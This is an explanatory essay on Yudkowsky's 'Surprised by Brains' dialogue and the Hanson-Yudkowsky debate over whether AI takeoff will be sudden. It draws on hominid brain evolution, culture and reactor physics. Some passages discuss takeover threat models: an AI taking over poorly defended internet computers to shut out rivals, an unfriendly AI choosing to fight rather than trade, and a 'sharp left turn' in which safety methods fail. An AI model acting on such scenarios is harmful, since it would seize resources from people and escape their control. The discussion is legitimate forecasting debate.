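# "Surprised by Brains": Yudkowsky's hominid analogy for sudden AI progress

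## The 2008 dialogue and the argument it makes

*Surprised by Brains* is a short dialogue about forecasting that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 23 November 2008. Its two speakers, a Believer and a Skeptic, have watched the universe from its beginning to the appearance of early humans without ever meeting an intelligence. They argue over what brains and language might do. Neither mentions AI, but Yudkowsky wrote the piece for a debate about AI, and people have since cited it in arguments over whether AI progress will be sudden.

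His opponent in that debate was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. They disagreed about FOOM, Yudkowsky's word for a very fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, in which one AI would repeatedly improve its own design, each time becoming better at making the next improvement. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

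Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson reasoned from the history of growth, which he saw as mostly steady with a few abrupt accelerations: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He expected another such transition to cut the doubling time of growth to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky distrusted this series. He argued that Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, depends on human engineers who think at a certain speed, so nobody should extend the curve past the point where much faster minds do the engineering. To show what such a change of causes looks like, he began with the origin of life in "The First World Takeover" (19 November), continued through cells and DNA in "Life's Story Continues" (21 November), and reached the hominids in *Surprised by Brains* (23 November).

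Yudkowsky uses "hominids" to mean the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees. An optimization process, in his usage, is anything that searches many possible designs and settles on ones that score well, such as natural selection or a human designer. The search space is the set of all designs the process could in principle reach. In his example, randomly shuffling a car's parts almost never produces anything that rolls, so a process that reliably produces cars is finding a tiny part of a huge space. Before life, nothing searched this way, since a star that burned for a long time did not make the next star burn longer. The first replicator made copies of itself, some with errors. A few of those altered copies replicated better than the original, so each success became the starting point for the next try.

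### The dialogue

The Believer opens by arguing that evolution has needed hundreds of thousands of years for each new adaptation with many working parts, and that brains that build on one another's efforts will design such things much faster. The Skeptic takes this to mean about 50 percent faster, in which case brains would take the lead after another eight billion years, by which time the Sun will have swollen up. (Evolution has a head start of about four billion years, which a rival working 1.5 times as fast would make up in eight billion.) The Believer means a thousand times faster. At that rate, brains would take about four million years to match everything evolution has ever done, and would produce whole complex machines in centuries.

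The Skeptic replies that nothing in the record supports this. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and all that hominids have added is "low-bandwidth signals over their vocal cords". The Believer cites the first replicator as an earlier case of something unprecedented happening. The Skeptic accepts the example but argues that replicators have since provided a great many examples of optimization, that progress through the search space takes millions of years in all of them, and that there is no reason to expect brains to be different. This is the Skeptic's best point, but all those examples come from natural selection, so they don't show how fast another optimization process could work.

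The Believer answers that natural selection began by accident, while brains are the product of long optimization and are far more sophisticated, as one can see by looking at them. This is a weak argument, and the Skeptic objects that a hand axe hardly compares with a dividing cell. Brains may be good for chipping stone in a hurry and useless for detailed work, the Skeptic says, and even if they are not, diminishing returns must set in somewhere. The Believer points out that hominid brains keep getting larger, as though the payoff from further improvement were rising. The Skeptic attributes that to sexual selection, and asks what odds the Believer would give on a planet-sized brain inventing some complex new mechanism within one day. After some thought the Believer says ten percent, and the Skeptic chokes.

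The Skeptic then objects that brains have no equipment for building things. Cells have ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, but hominids, however well they think, will only run about on the grassland in highly optimized patterns until they get tired. The Believer replies that life once managed without ribosomes and that brains will think of some way to make things, but cannot say how, and the Skeptic complains of "magic fairy dust". Humans eventually did it with hands, fire, kilns and machine tools, which nobody could have predicted from the biology of the time. Still, "they'll think of a way" could defend any prediction about any mind, so the Believer is right here without having given the Skeptic a reason to agree.

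The Believer comes closer to describing a mechanism when the Skeptic asks for one factor that would make brains fast. Evolution tests mutations by trying them on real organisms, millions of times over. The Believer answers that a brain can use abstraction. It looks at a few designs, does some complicated processing, and leaps to a much better one, because the search space is "compressible". The Skeptic thinks this sounds like clairvoyance, but a toy example shows how it could work. A machine with 100 yes-or-no design choices has 2^100 possible designs, about 10^30, which is far too many to test. Now suppose the designer notices that the machine consists of ten parts with ten choices each, and that the parts do not affect one another. Each part has 2^10 = 1,024 versions, so 10,240 tests are enough to find the best machine. The shortcut works because the search space has a structure that a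 mind can discover and use.

Readers pressed on this point in the comments. One objected that the set of all possible programs is not compressible as a whole, so that an AI searching it for a better AI might find no shortcut. Another replied that human programmers face the same set, work within a small part of it, and do very well there. A further comment took some of the shine off the contrast between evolution and brains. Nature compressed its own search long before brains came along: once animals have bilateral symmetry, evolution need not try out centipedes with an odd number of legs. (Somebody answered that evolution had merely confined itself to one region of the space, which is different from understanding it.)

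The last exchange is about why the future should belong only to the ideas of hominids and not also to those of chimpanzees. After a digression on the economics of trade, the Skeptic argues that the two lineages separated only a few million years ago and share 95 percent of their genome, so nearly all the optimization that went into one brain also went into the other. If hominids can trade ideas, then chimpanzees should manage it 95 percent as well, and they will have learned to talk long before anyone builds a cell. The Believer suggests that returns on brain complexity might be discontinuous. A discontinuity is an advance that puts a measure of progress far above its earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of past progress it equals. Asked why there should be one, the Believer lists several possible causes, admits that they are hard to untangle, and predicts that in "a mere ten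 or twenty million years" neither of them will have a choice about believing it. The Skeptic's mistake is to assume that brains with similar genomes must be equally similar in ability, when a small genetic difference can produce a large difference in ability.

### How the Believer's guesses turned out

The Believer sounds reckless from start to finish, and is too cautious almost every time.

| The Believer's guess | What happened |
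|---|---|
| Many brains together will design a complex machine in centuries | One programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in June 2008 |
| A brain the size of a planet has a 10 percent chance of producing a new complex design in a day | The same programmer does it with a brain of about 1.4 kilograms |
| In a billion years, more highly evolved brains will design a thousand-part machine in a decade | The Saturn V rocket, with some three million parts, went from approval to first flight in under six years |
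| As little as a million years may pass between the first accurate digital storage and machines as complicated as cells | Writing is about 5,000 years old, and phone chips already have billions of transistors |
| The matter will be beyond dispute in ten or twenty million years | Hand axes are less than two million years old |

Yudkowsky uses the joke to make the serious point that what happened went well beyond the wildest forecast that would have sounded sane to someone who knew only evolution. But he wrote the Believer's lines already knowing the outcome, so the guesses don't count as a track record of real forecasts. Real enthusiasts for a new technology often predict too much.

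### Two claims

Without the comedy, the dialogue contains two arguments. One of them is about extrapolation:

1. Until the hominids, every complex design on Earth came from natural selection, and took hundreds of thousands of years or more.
2. That pace came from the way natural selection searches, by blind variation and trials on living organisms.
3. Brains with language search in another way, and they pass on what they find.
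4. So the old pace was no guide to what brains would do. More generally, a forecast from the past pace of change can fail badly when a new kind of optimization process appears.

The other is about returns on brain complexity:

1. Hominid and chimpanzee brains share nearly all of their evolutionary history.
2. Hominids went on to build rockets, and chimpanzees did not.
3. So a small improvement in brains can bring a very large jump in results.

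Someone can accept the claim about extrapolation and reject the one about returns. If chimpanzees had turned out to be 95 percent as good at engineering as humans, ability would have risen quite smoothly with the quality of the brain, but evolution's pace would still have been useless for predicting what primates would build. In the debate over AI, the failure of extrapolation is an answer to people who dismiss a FOOM because economic history contains nothing like it. Discontinuous returns would mean that a modest change in an AI's design could be enough to set one off.

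Extending the argument from brains to AI also requires assuming that a self-improving AI would be a new kind of optimizer, as brains were. The dialogue leaves this premise out, but Yudkowsky had argued for it in a June 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Evolution builds better animals while the cycle of mutation and selection stays almost the same, and scientists build better theories with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be changing the thing that does the improving. Yudkowsky called even this argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

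The claim about returns depends on what caused the human jump, which the Believer could only guess at. The claim about extrapolation is easier to test because it is about forecasting.

### What a forecaster would have scored

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the roughly four billion years of life on Earth are divided into about 4,000 steps of a million years, the last of which includes all of farming, writing and industry. At the start of each step, a forecaster predicts what it will bring. Suppose also that ten of the steps contain a real break with the past. This is generous, since Hanson's list of dramatic events in the fossil record had only five, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals, and the appearance of humans would make six. A forecaster who always predicts more of the same is right 3,990 times, or 99.75 percent of the time, while one who always predicts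 a break is right ten times, or 0.25 percent. The Skeptic's habit of predicting more of the same scores far better by any ordinary measure, but it misses every event that made the planet what it is.

A forecaster who understood something about causes could do better than either. Suppose they pick out 40 steps in which some new way of searching seems to be getting started, give each a one-in-five chance of a break, and catch eight of the ten breaks. The other 32 are false alarms, but this record is still far more useful than the other two. Its usefulness depends on how good the signs are, and the dialogue offers little evidence about that, because it has only one alarm and Yudkowsky picked a true one. Animal brains go back some 600 million years. A Believer who had been just as impressed by the earliest of them would have been wrong for nearly 600 steps in a row. One commenter under *Surprised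 by Brains* pointed out that at a random moment before human brains appeared, the Believer would have had a much harder time saying when anything was going to happen.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own signs were imprecise. Five days before the dialogue, in "The Weak Inside View", he had sorted forecasting problems by what a forecaster can know. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before it flies because they understand each piece. Planners of familiar kinds of projects are usually too optimistic, so the record of similar projects predicts better than a detailed plan. When something new comes along and the underlying causes change, he thought that record fails too, and the best anyone can do is picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the support is heavily on one side. He was willing to say that things should speed up, but not by how much.

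### The charge of surface analogy

In June 2008, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky had attacked the sort of reasoning that this dialogue seems to use. MinibearRex (2012), in *Seq Rerun Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, summarized the post as arguing that things that look alike need not work alike, and that studying one seldom explains the other unless the two are alike at a deep level. Hanson protested in a comment on the post that he had tried to interpret his growth transitions in terms of deeper causes, and that Yudkowsky still kept calling them surface similarity.

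A reader of *Surprised by Brains* asked how its argument was more than a surface analogy. Yudkowsky answered that it was a surface analogy: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Another reader called the piece a brilliant parable that argued for possibility but had no bearing on probability. A third wondered whether humans' effect on other species, some now extinct and others flourishing, might hint at what a rapidly improving AI would do to people. Yudkowsky would not take the analogy that far, writing that AIs are not like humans and that their arrival will not be like the arrival of human intelligence. He used knowledge from outside his analogies to choose them, and he meant this one chiefly to counter absurdity bias.

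The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds ridiculous. It usually saves effort, but it becomes a bias when it keeps a person from examining a claim that deserves it. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a man who hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and refuses to think about it any further. The dialogue works well against that habit because it shows readers a true forecast that sounds absurd. However, many more false forecasts than true ones sound absurd.

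Hanson already granted that the past could mislead. When Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if his series of growth transitions failed to continue, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. He was asking for a reason to expect one particular break with the past, in which a single AI suddenly overtakes everyone else.

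## Why the human lineage pulled ahead of chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues, in part, that minds can improve abruptly, and he uses the human lineage as his example. In the version Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the Believer lists five possible causes.

One explanation is that learning compounds while an animal grows up. Each thing it learns makes the next easier to learn, so a small advantage keeps growing. In an invented example, an animal whose skills grow by 20 percent a year for ten years ends up with about 6 times the skill it started with, while one whose skills grow by 25 percent a year for fifteen years ends up with about 28 times.

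Better abstraction could have a similar effect, since a slightly better ability to find patterns might make search much faster. In the earlier example of a machine with 100 yes-or-no choices, a mind that notices only that the machine has two independent halves still needs about two million billion tests, while one that notices all ten independent parts needs 10,240.

A brain might also have become powerful enough to control itself, for instance by directing its own attention and practice, so that each gain in control improved everything else it did. Or thinking might have a critical threshold, with "a single missing gear" making the difference between walking and flying. Finally, hominids may have reached a steep slope in the fitness landscape (a map of how well each possible genome reproduces), where one beneficial change led to the next. Chimpanzees may never have started along it.

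The Believer adds that all five explanations could be true and that their effects could multiply. Five separate threefold advantages would make a 243-fold one, so no single cause needs to be dramatic. But guesses this flexible could account for almost any gap. The explanations also imply different histories. A missing gear implies that ability jumped within a short time, while a slope implies a long series of unremarkable changes.

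### Cascades, cycles and insight

A day after the dialogue, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008), Yudkowsky favored the slope as the explanation, though he called this a guess. He described a cascade, in which one development leads to another, and wrote that "we fell up the stairs". Modeling other apes' minds might have led to modeling one's own, which helped with language, which led to politics, which increased the selection pressure for outwitting rivals, meaning that those better at it left more descendants. Natural selection need not have sped up at any point in this process.

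Yudkowsky interpreted farming in the same way. He argued that a hundred times as many people would not do a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing existed. But settled farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing, while food surpluses let some people spend their lives on a single subject. He conceded that it is very hard to predict what will cascade, and that the human case is a single example.

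Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Evolution rarely produces such general solutions. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. They never evolve general addition, because by then the special cases cover nearly everything they encounter. The ribosome is an exception, since it can build far more proteins than it first did. He expected an AI's growth to jump when it became able to do AI theory itself.

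A cycle is a process that feeds its output back in as input, in the same way each time. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team tested in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, so after n generations the reaction is k^n times as strong as at the start. Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006. Over 10,000 generations,

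1.0006^10,000 ≈ 403, while 0.9994^10,000 ≈ 1/404.

A difference of about a tenth of a percent in k separates a 400-fold rise from a fall to 1/400. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers, so it would have been dangerous to assume that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

Yudkowsky did not expect self-improvement to run as smoothly as a nuclear chain reaction. Fissions are much alike, but each software improvement works only once, and the AI must then invent a different one of unknown difficulty. He thought an observer taking a broad view might still ask about the AI's average k. But that average can mislead. If k is 1.3, 0.7, 1.2 and 0.8 over four rounds of improvement, it averages exactly 1, yet the process ends about 13 percent weaker than it began.

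One commenter thought the reactor story favored Hanson. Fermi had made an exact prediction from a theory, and in this debate Hanson had a model, while Yudkowsky kept warning that models fail. Another commenter replied that Hanson had only fitted a rough trend to a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. Both had a point. The reactor shows that a tiny change can shift a self-feeding process from decay to growth, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is near that threshold.

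### Returns on cognitive investment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) said a proper model would have to measure returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI's ability to think improves when it uses that ability to get more computing power or better algorithms. He represented these returns with a metaphorical k. If k is below 1, each round of reinvestment yields less than the one before and the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady, like that of the world economy. He said an intelligence explosion would require a "prompt" k well above 1.

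The word "prompt" comes from reactor physics. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k was only 0.9946, so growth depended on these delayed neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, or 14 times in 28 minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, each doubling would have taken a tenth of a second, and all 14 less than a second and a half. For an AI, rewriting its own code would be a prompt investment, while building a chip factory would be a slow, delayed one.

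Yudkowsky cited hominid evolution as evidence against the argument that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. He took the human brain to be about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and observed that the evolution of modern humans from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had plainly not required a brain a hundred times larger.

Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in its immune system. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox: more efficient lighting, for example, can lead people to spend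 more on light.

Yudkowsky also drew on the mathematics of natural selection, in which a mutation that raises its bearers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, that takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had given only a tenth of that advantage, each would have had a 0.6 percent chance of spreading and needed 8,750 generations, so progress would have slowed greatly. Yet he put the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years, and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at 1.8 million. He concluded that returns had not fallen off sharply. If steady outside pressure from natural selection could achieve this, he reasoned, an AI that used each gain to get better at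 improving itself should progress much faster.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that fossils can settle little. Competition among hominids probably came to depend more and more on brains, so fast progress doesn't prove that each improvement brought a larger benefit than the last. Runaway sexual selection could have made small gains in wit greatly increase reproductive success. Reproductive success is also a poor measure of thinking (the mathematician John von Neumann, for example, had one child). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has since objected that evolution was hardly selecting for technological ability. Yudkowsky proposed turning each side's position into explicit growth curves and testing them against history, but he left this as an open problem and expected at most a few yes-or-no answers.

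The harder problem is that the human advantage may have come from what he called one-time gains. Humans outnumber chimpanzees and can talk, which lets them pool knowledge. If pooling explains most of the gap, larger brains or better algorithms will not produce the same gain again. Yudkowsky answered that humans may have barely crossed this threshold, since nobody can copy a complete skill into another person's head, and that it would be odd if no large thresholds remained. But he acknowledged that going from no pooling to a little might be worth more than going from a little to nearly perfect. His answer allows for further gains but doesn't show that they would be large, and much depends on how much of the human advantage came from individual brains.

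### Brains

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped invent a new way of counting the neurons in a brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarizes the result by calling the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", whose abilities may simply reflect its number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and that the neurons are distributed among its main parts in the usual proportions. The counts below come from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, *The elephant brain in numbers* and *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

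| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 86 billion | about 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | about 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and about twice as many in the cortex. The cortical figure is uncertain because three studies of human brains produced averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, which are 1.3 to 2.6 times the chimpanzee number. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans and other great apes have the same cortical layers, with the same proportions of cell types in them. But the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological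 estimation of total cell numbers*.

These counts show no sign of a missing gear, although they would not reveal a change in wiring. They are equally compatible with very steep returns on a doubling or tripling of neurons and with modest returns that something outside the individual brain then multiplied. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominid that lived on the island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimeters, no larger than a great ape's.

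The timing of the growth is a little more informative. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, fitted statistical models to 285 hominid skulls, allowing for body size and uncertainty about the family tree. They found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the more recent ones. This counts against the older view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long pauses, and it is consistent with a feedback between brains and something like language or culture. However, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* describes a sharper change, a "phase shift" when the genus *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago.

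*Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, August 2026) compares fossil skulls with stone tools. Brain volume roughly doubled over about two million years, in two phases of growth and two of standstill. The number of steps in making a tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago, then rose. Brains had therefore been growing for well over a million years before toolmaking became much more elaborate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a slightly better brain quickly brings much better results. However, toolmakers did learn to get more cutting edge out of each stone during that time, and skills that didn't use stone left few traces.

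Ben-Dor and Barkai also found the length of the trend remarkable. In an earlier survey of 251 fossil trait sequences, change in a consistent direction was the best explanation for only 5 percent. Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest looking for a problem that grows because each response to it creates the next problem, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by "falling up the stairs."

### Culture and copying

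Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows because each generation learns from the last and adds to it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that without this inheritance individual humans would not be much more intelligent than other apes, and Hanson interprets the research on human uniqueness similarly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when hominids began to fix stone points to wooden shafts and to make tools using techniques that are hard to learn just by watching. These dates agree fairly well with the late rise in the number of toolmaking steps.

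Accumulation depends on accurate copying, as Lewis and Laland, among others whom *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* cites, have argued. The simplest case shows why. Suppose the inventor of a skill teaches one person, who teaches one more, and so on, and each lesson succeeds with probability p. The expected number of people who ever hold the skill is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

At p = 0.90 that is 10 people, and at p = 0.95 it is 20, so raising accuracy by five percentage points doubles how long the skill lasts.

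Suppose that one holder in fifteen finds an improvement, which starts a chain of its own. At p = 0.90 each chain produces an average of 0.67 new chains and the tradition dies out, but at p = 0.95 it produces 1.33 and the tradition grows. This average corresponds to k in the reactor. A slight improvement in teaching or language could therefore have had an enormous effect without any jump in the intelligence of individuals.

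Richer models also have a threshold. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 percent accurate, if members of the population already learned from one another. If the population began with mostly solitary learners, copying had to be almost perfect, which may help to explain why other apes never crossed the threshold. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory studies in which chains of people improved paper airplanes and hand axes more reliably when they could teach or talk, though in some experiments copying whatever had worked best was enough. *Culture without copying or selection* points out that accuracy depends partly on what people are copying, so a single fixed p is also a simplification.

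### Learning that no longer died

If culture made the difference, the human jump may be a poor guide to AI, as Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People often cite human evolution to support this prediction.

Pope argues that animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but before culture almost all of that learning was lost when they died, and only genes carried anything forward. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still adds updates about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, and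 the improvement began to matter once learning could accumulate across generations.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they put most of their computing power directly into training one large model. They do not train a million small models for billions of steps each, delete them all, and keep only a slight adjustment to the design. Each new model does start from scratch, but it also uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing the computation from all earlier models would add only about 11 percent to the newest model's total.

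Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible, through AIs that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expected a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans. Pope's account explains why tools lagged so far behind brains, which Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth does not. Its 100,000-fold figure is much weaker, because Pope assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one step of evolution, and also assumes the share of learning that culture saves.

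Farming is a problem for Pope's explanation. Cumulative culture was already more than 100,000 years old when people took up farming, independently in about six places, and their numbers and technology began to grow far faster. If the preservation of learning was the whole explanation, something else must account for the timing of this second jump. One proposal is that early *Homo sapiens* used their large brains poorly and evolution kept improving those brains. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but many of those changes may be adaptations to milk and wheat or changes in skin color. A milder climate after the last ice age could also explain why farming began in several places within a few thousand years.

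Pope's mechanism can account for some of what followed. Writing keeps knowledge from dying with the people who hold it, and *Game-Changing Innovations* models inventions of this kind as letting a society's stock of skills grow abruptly even if its population stays the same. But Pope described the human case as culture getting past one particular bottleneck. If writing removed another more than 100,000 years later, then a process that already preserves what it learns can still speed up sharply when a better way to preserve it appears.

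## Hanson's reply that innovations spread

Hanson based his reply to the dialogue on the fact that a better way of preserving knowledge rarely stays with the people who invent it. In a short comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so when early humans stumbled on their key brain innovations, chimpanzees could not acquire them. The innovations could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation. Differences of language and culture slow this down, but innovations still leak out enough to limit the lead of the first people to have them. Hanson concluded that the key question was what barrier would stop future innovations from leaking in the same way.

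On this account, humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees both because the brain innovations were valuable and because only one lineage could have them. If much of the gap is due to the second cause, the human case is weak evidence about competitors who can copy each other.

A week earlier, in "Friendliness Factors" (16 November), Hanson had listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor outdoes the rest. The margin is smaller when information leaks or competitors share standards, and larger when the law stops them from sharing or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while the first farmers and industrialists won far less completely. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He thought that competitors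 with very different designs would differ more in their results, and that AI projects with different values would have less reason to share. An AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet might also be able to keep other AIs off them.

### Rewriting the mind

Yudkowsky found the answer to Hanson's question "entirely obvious". He expected an intelligence explosion to come mainly from rewrites of "brainware", the design of the mind itself. He thought AIs were unlikely to trade such improvements among themselves, and even if they did, humans could not use them, because humans can't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. He pointed out that people could now deliberately move human genes into chimpanzees, but only because humans had already gained an enormous lead in technology. Likewise, an AI able to upgrade human brains would be so advanced that it could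 build a much better brain from scratch with the same resources.

He was also shocked that Hanson treated Douglas Engelbart's computer mouse as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. Engelbart was an engineer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968, and Hanson considered him the closest real case of a small group using its own tools to build better tools. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson attributed this to tools needing not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community.

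Yudkowsky's distinction is real, since people can buy a computer mouse but not a bigger cortex. But it explains only why humans would fall behind AIs, not why one AI would stay ahead of other AIs, which might well be able to run its code. In his rejoinder, Hanson considered a society like the present one, but with one or more AIs and perhaps some ems (software copies of scanned human brains). He asked why one AI's innovations would not soon reach the others, and why an unfriendly AI would not use them to trade instead of going to war. He called this the key point and said he had been waiting for a clear argument on it.

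Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, had suggested that secrecy might keep innovations from spreading. The first project able to run ems for less than the cost of human researchers could put them to work on its own designs, and would get far more research from each dollar than its rivals. Selling the technology would mean losing control of it. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their source code private and sell services. The economist James Miller objected that a slower rival with good long-term prospects could raise all the money it wanted, so the leader's earnings would not keep it ahead. That answers the point about money, but a well-funded rival would still need time to catch up.

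### Trade with a weaker party

In the dialogue, the Skeptic argues that hominids will trade with chimpanzees because of comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in a day a hominid can make 10 hand axes or gather 20 baskets of fruit, while a chimpanzee can make 1 axe or gather 10 baskets. To make an axe, the hominid gives up 2 baskets of fruit and the chimpanzee gives up 10. If the hominid trades the chimpanzee one axe for 5 baskets, the hominid gains 3 baskets and the chimpanzee gains 5.

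The Believer answers that nothing a chimpanzee can provide is worth the effort of explaining an idea to it. In the example, if the hominid had to spend a fifth of a day explaining each exchange, it would lose 4 baskets to gain 3. But if one period of teaching were enough, later exchanges could make up for it. Thirty days of teaching would mean 600 fewer baskets, which the hominid would recover after 200 exchanges. The Believer's objection therefore works only if teaching is close to impossible, as it is for chimpanzees and rocket design. This is less clear for humans and an AI, and two AIs of similar design might need no explanations at all.

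A reader of the dialogue raised a more serious problem. Ricardo's principle compares trading with leaving the other party alone, and omits the option of taking what the other party has. Suppose the hominid could gather 30 baskets a day instead of 20 by driving the chimpanzee away from its trees. It would gain 10 baskets a day, before any losses from the fight, compared with 3 from trading once a day. Humans often have good reason not to take each other's property, because a person's skills are usually worth more. An AI might care more about other people's computers than about their skills. Whether it trades or fights would then depend largely on how much stronger it is, which depends on whether its innovations have spread.

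### Which comparisons count

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which comparisons are useful for forecasting. Yudkowsky thought that farming and industry resembled a self-improving AI only on the surface. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson replied that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer's length and head mass matter for working out how hard it hits, but someone judging it as wall art needs to know its texture and color, and for that purpose a mask with the same coloring is similar to it. For machine minds, Hanson chose the abstractions of growth economics, which he said thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

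Yudkowsky answered on 20 November 2008, in "Whence Your Abstractions?", by asking how Hanson knew which abstraction to use. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, or because of what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method can work even for a poison nobody has drunk. Yudkowsky wrote that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the single word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson replied that everything is new to people at some point, and that they can only make sense of it using abstractions learned from older things.

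Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2010 post, "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter", which links back to the dialogue. Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases. He objected to people who say they are taking it and then stop arguing, when the dispute is usually over which cases are similar. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the same objection with the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. The bomb would transform the economy in minutes, far faster than any past transition, but nobody would doubt the damage for that reason.

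Yudkowsky was right that the grouping needs justification. His criticism applies to the growth series but not to Hanson's comment about species. There Hanson identifies a cause, the leaking of information, and says where it operates and where it doesn't, which is the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky had asked for.

### Many tools or a few large discoveries

In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. Hanson argued against the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. He thought the answer depended on the size of the undiscovered insights into thinking in general, since a single very large one might put its finder too far ahead to catch before anyone could copy it.

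In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, Hanson said that innovation is mostly not "lumpy", meaning that it comes in many small steps and only occasionally in a big one. As evidence, he said that the most cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but he thought it no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He also regarded intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them fairly specific, so that no one discovery would provide most of it.

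Citations are weak evidence here because they measure how often researchers mention a paper, not how much it improves a machine. Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. By late 2026 that looks much too long, though he could still be right about the size of the steps.

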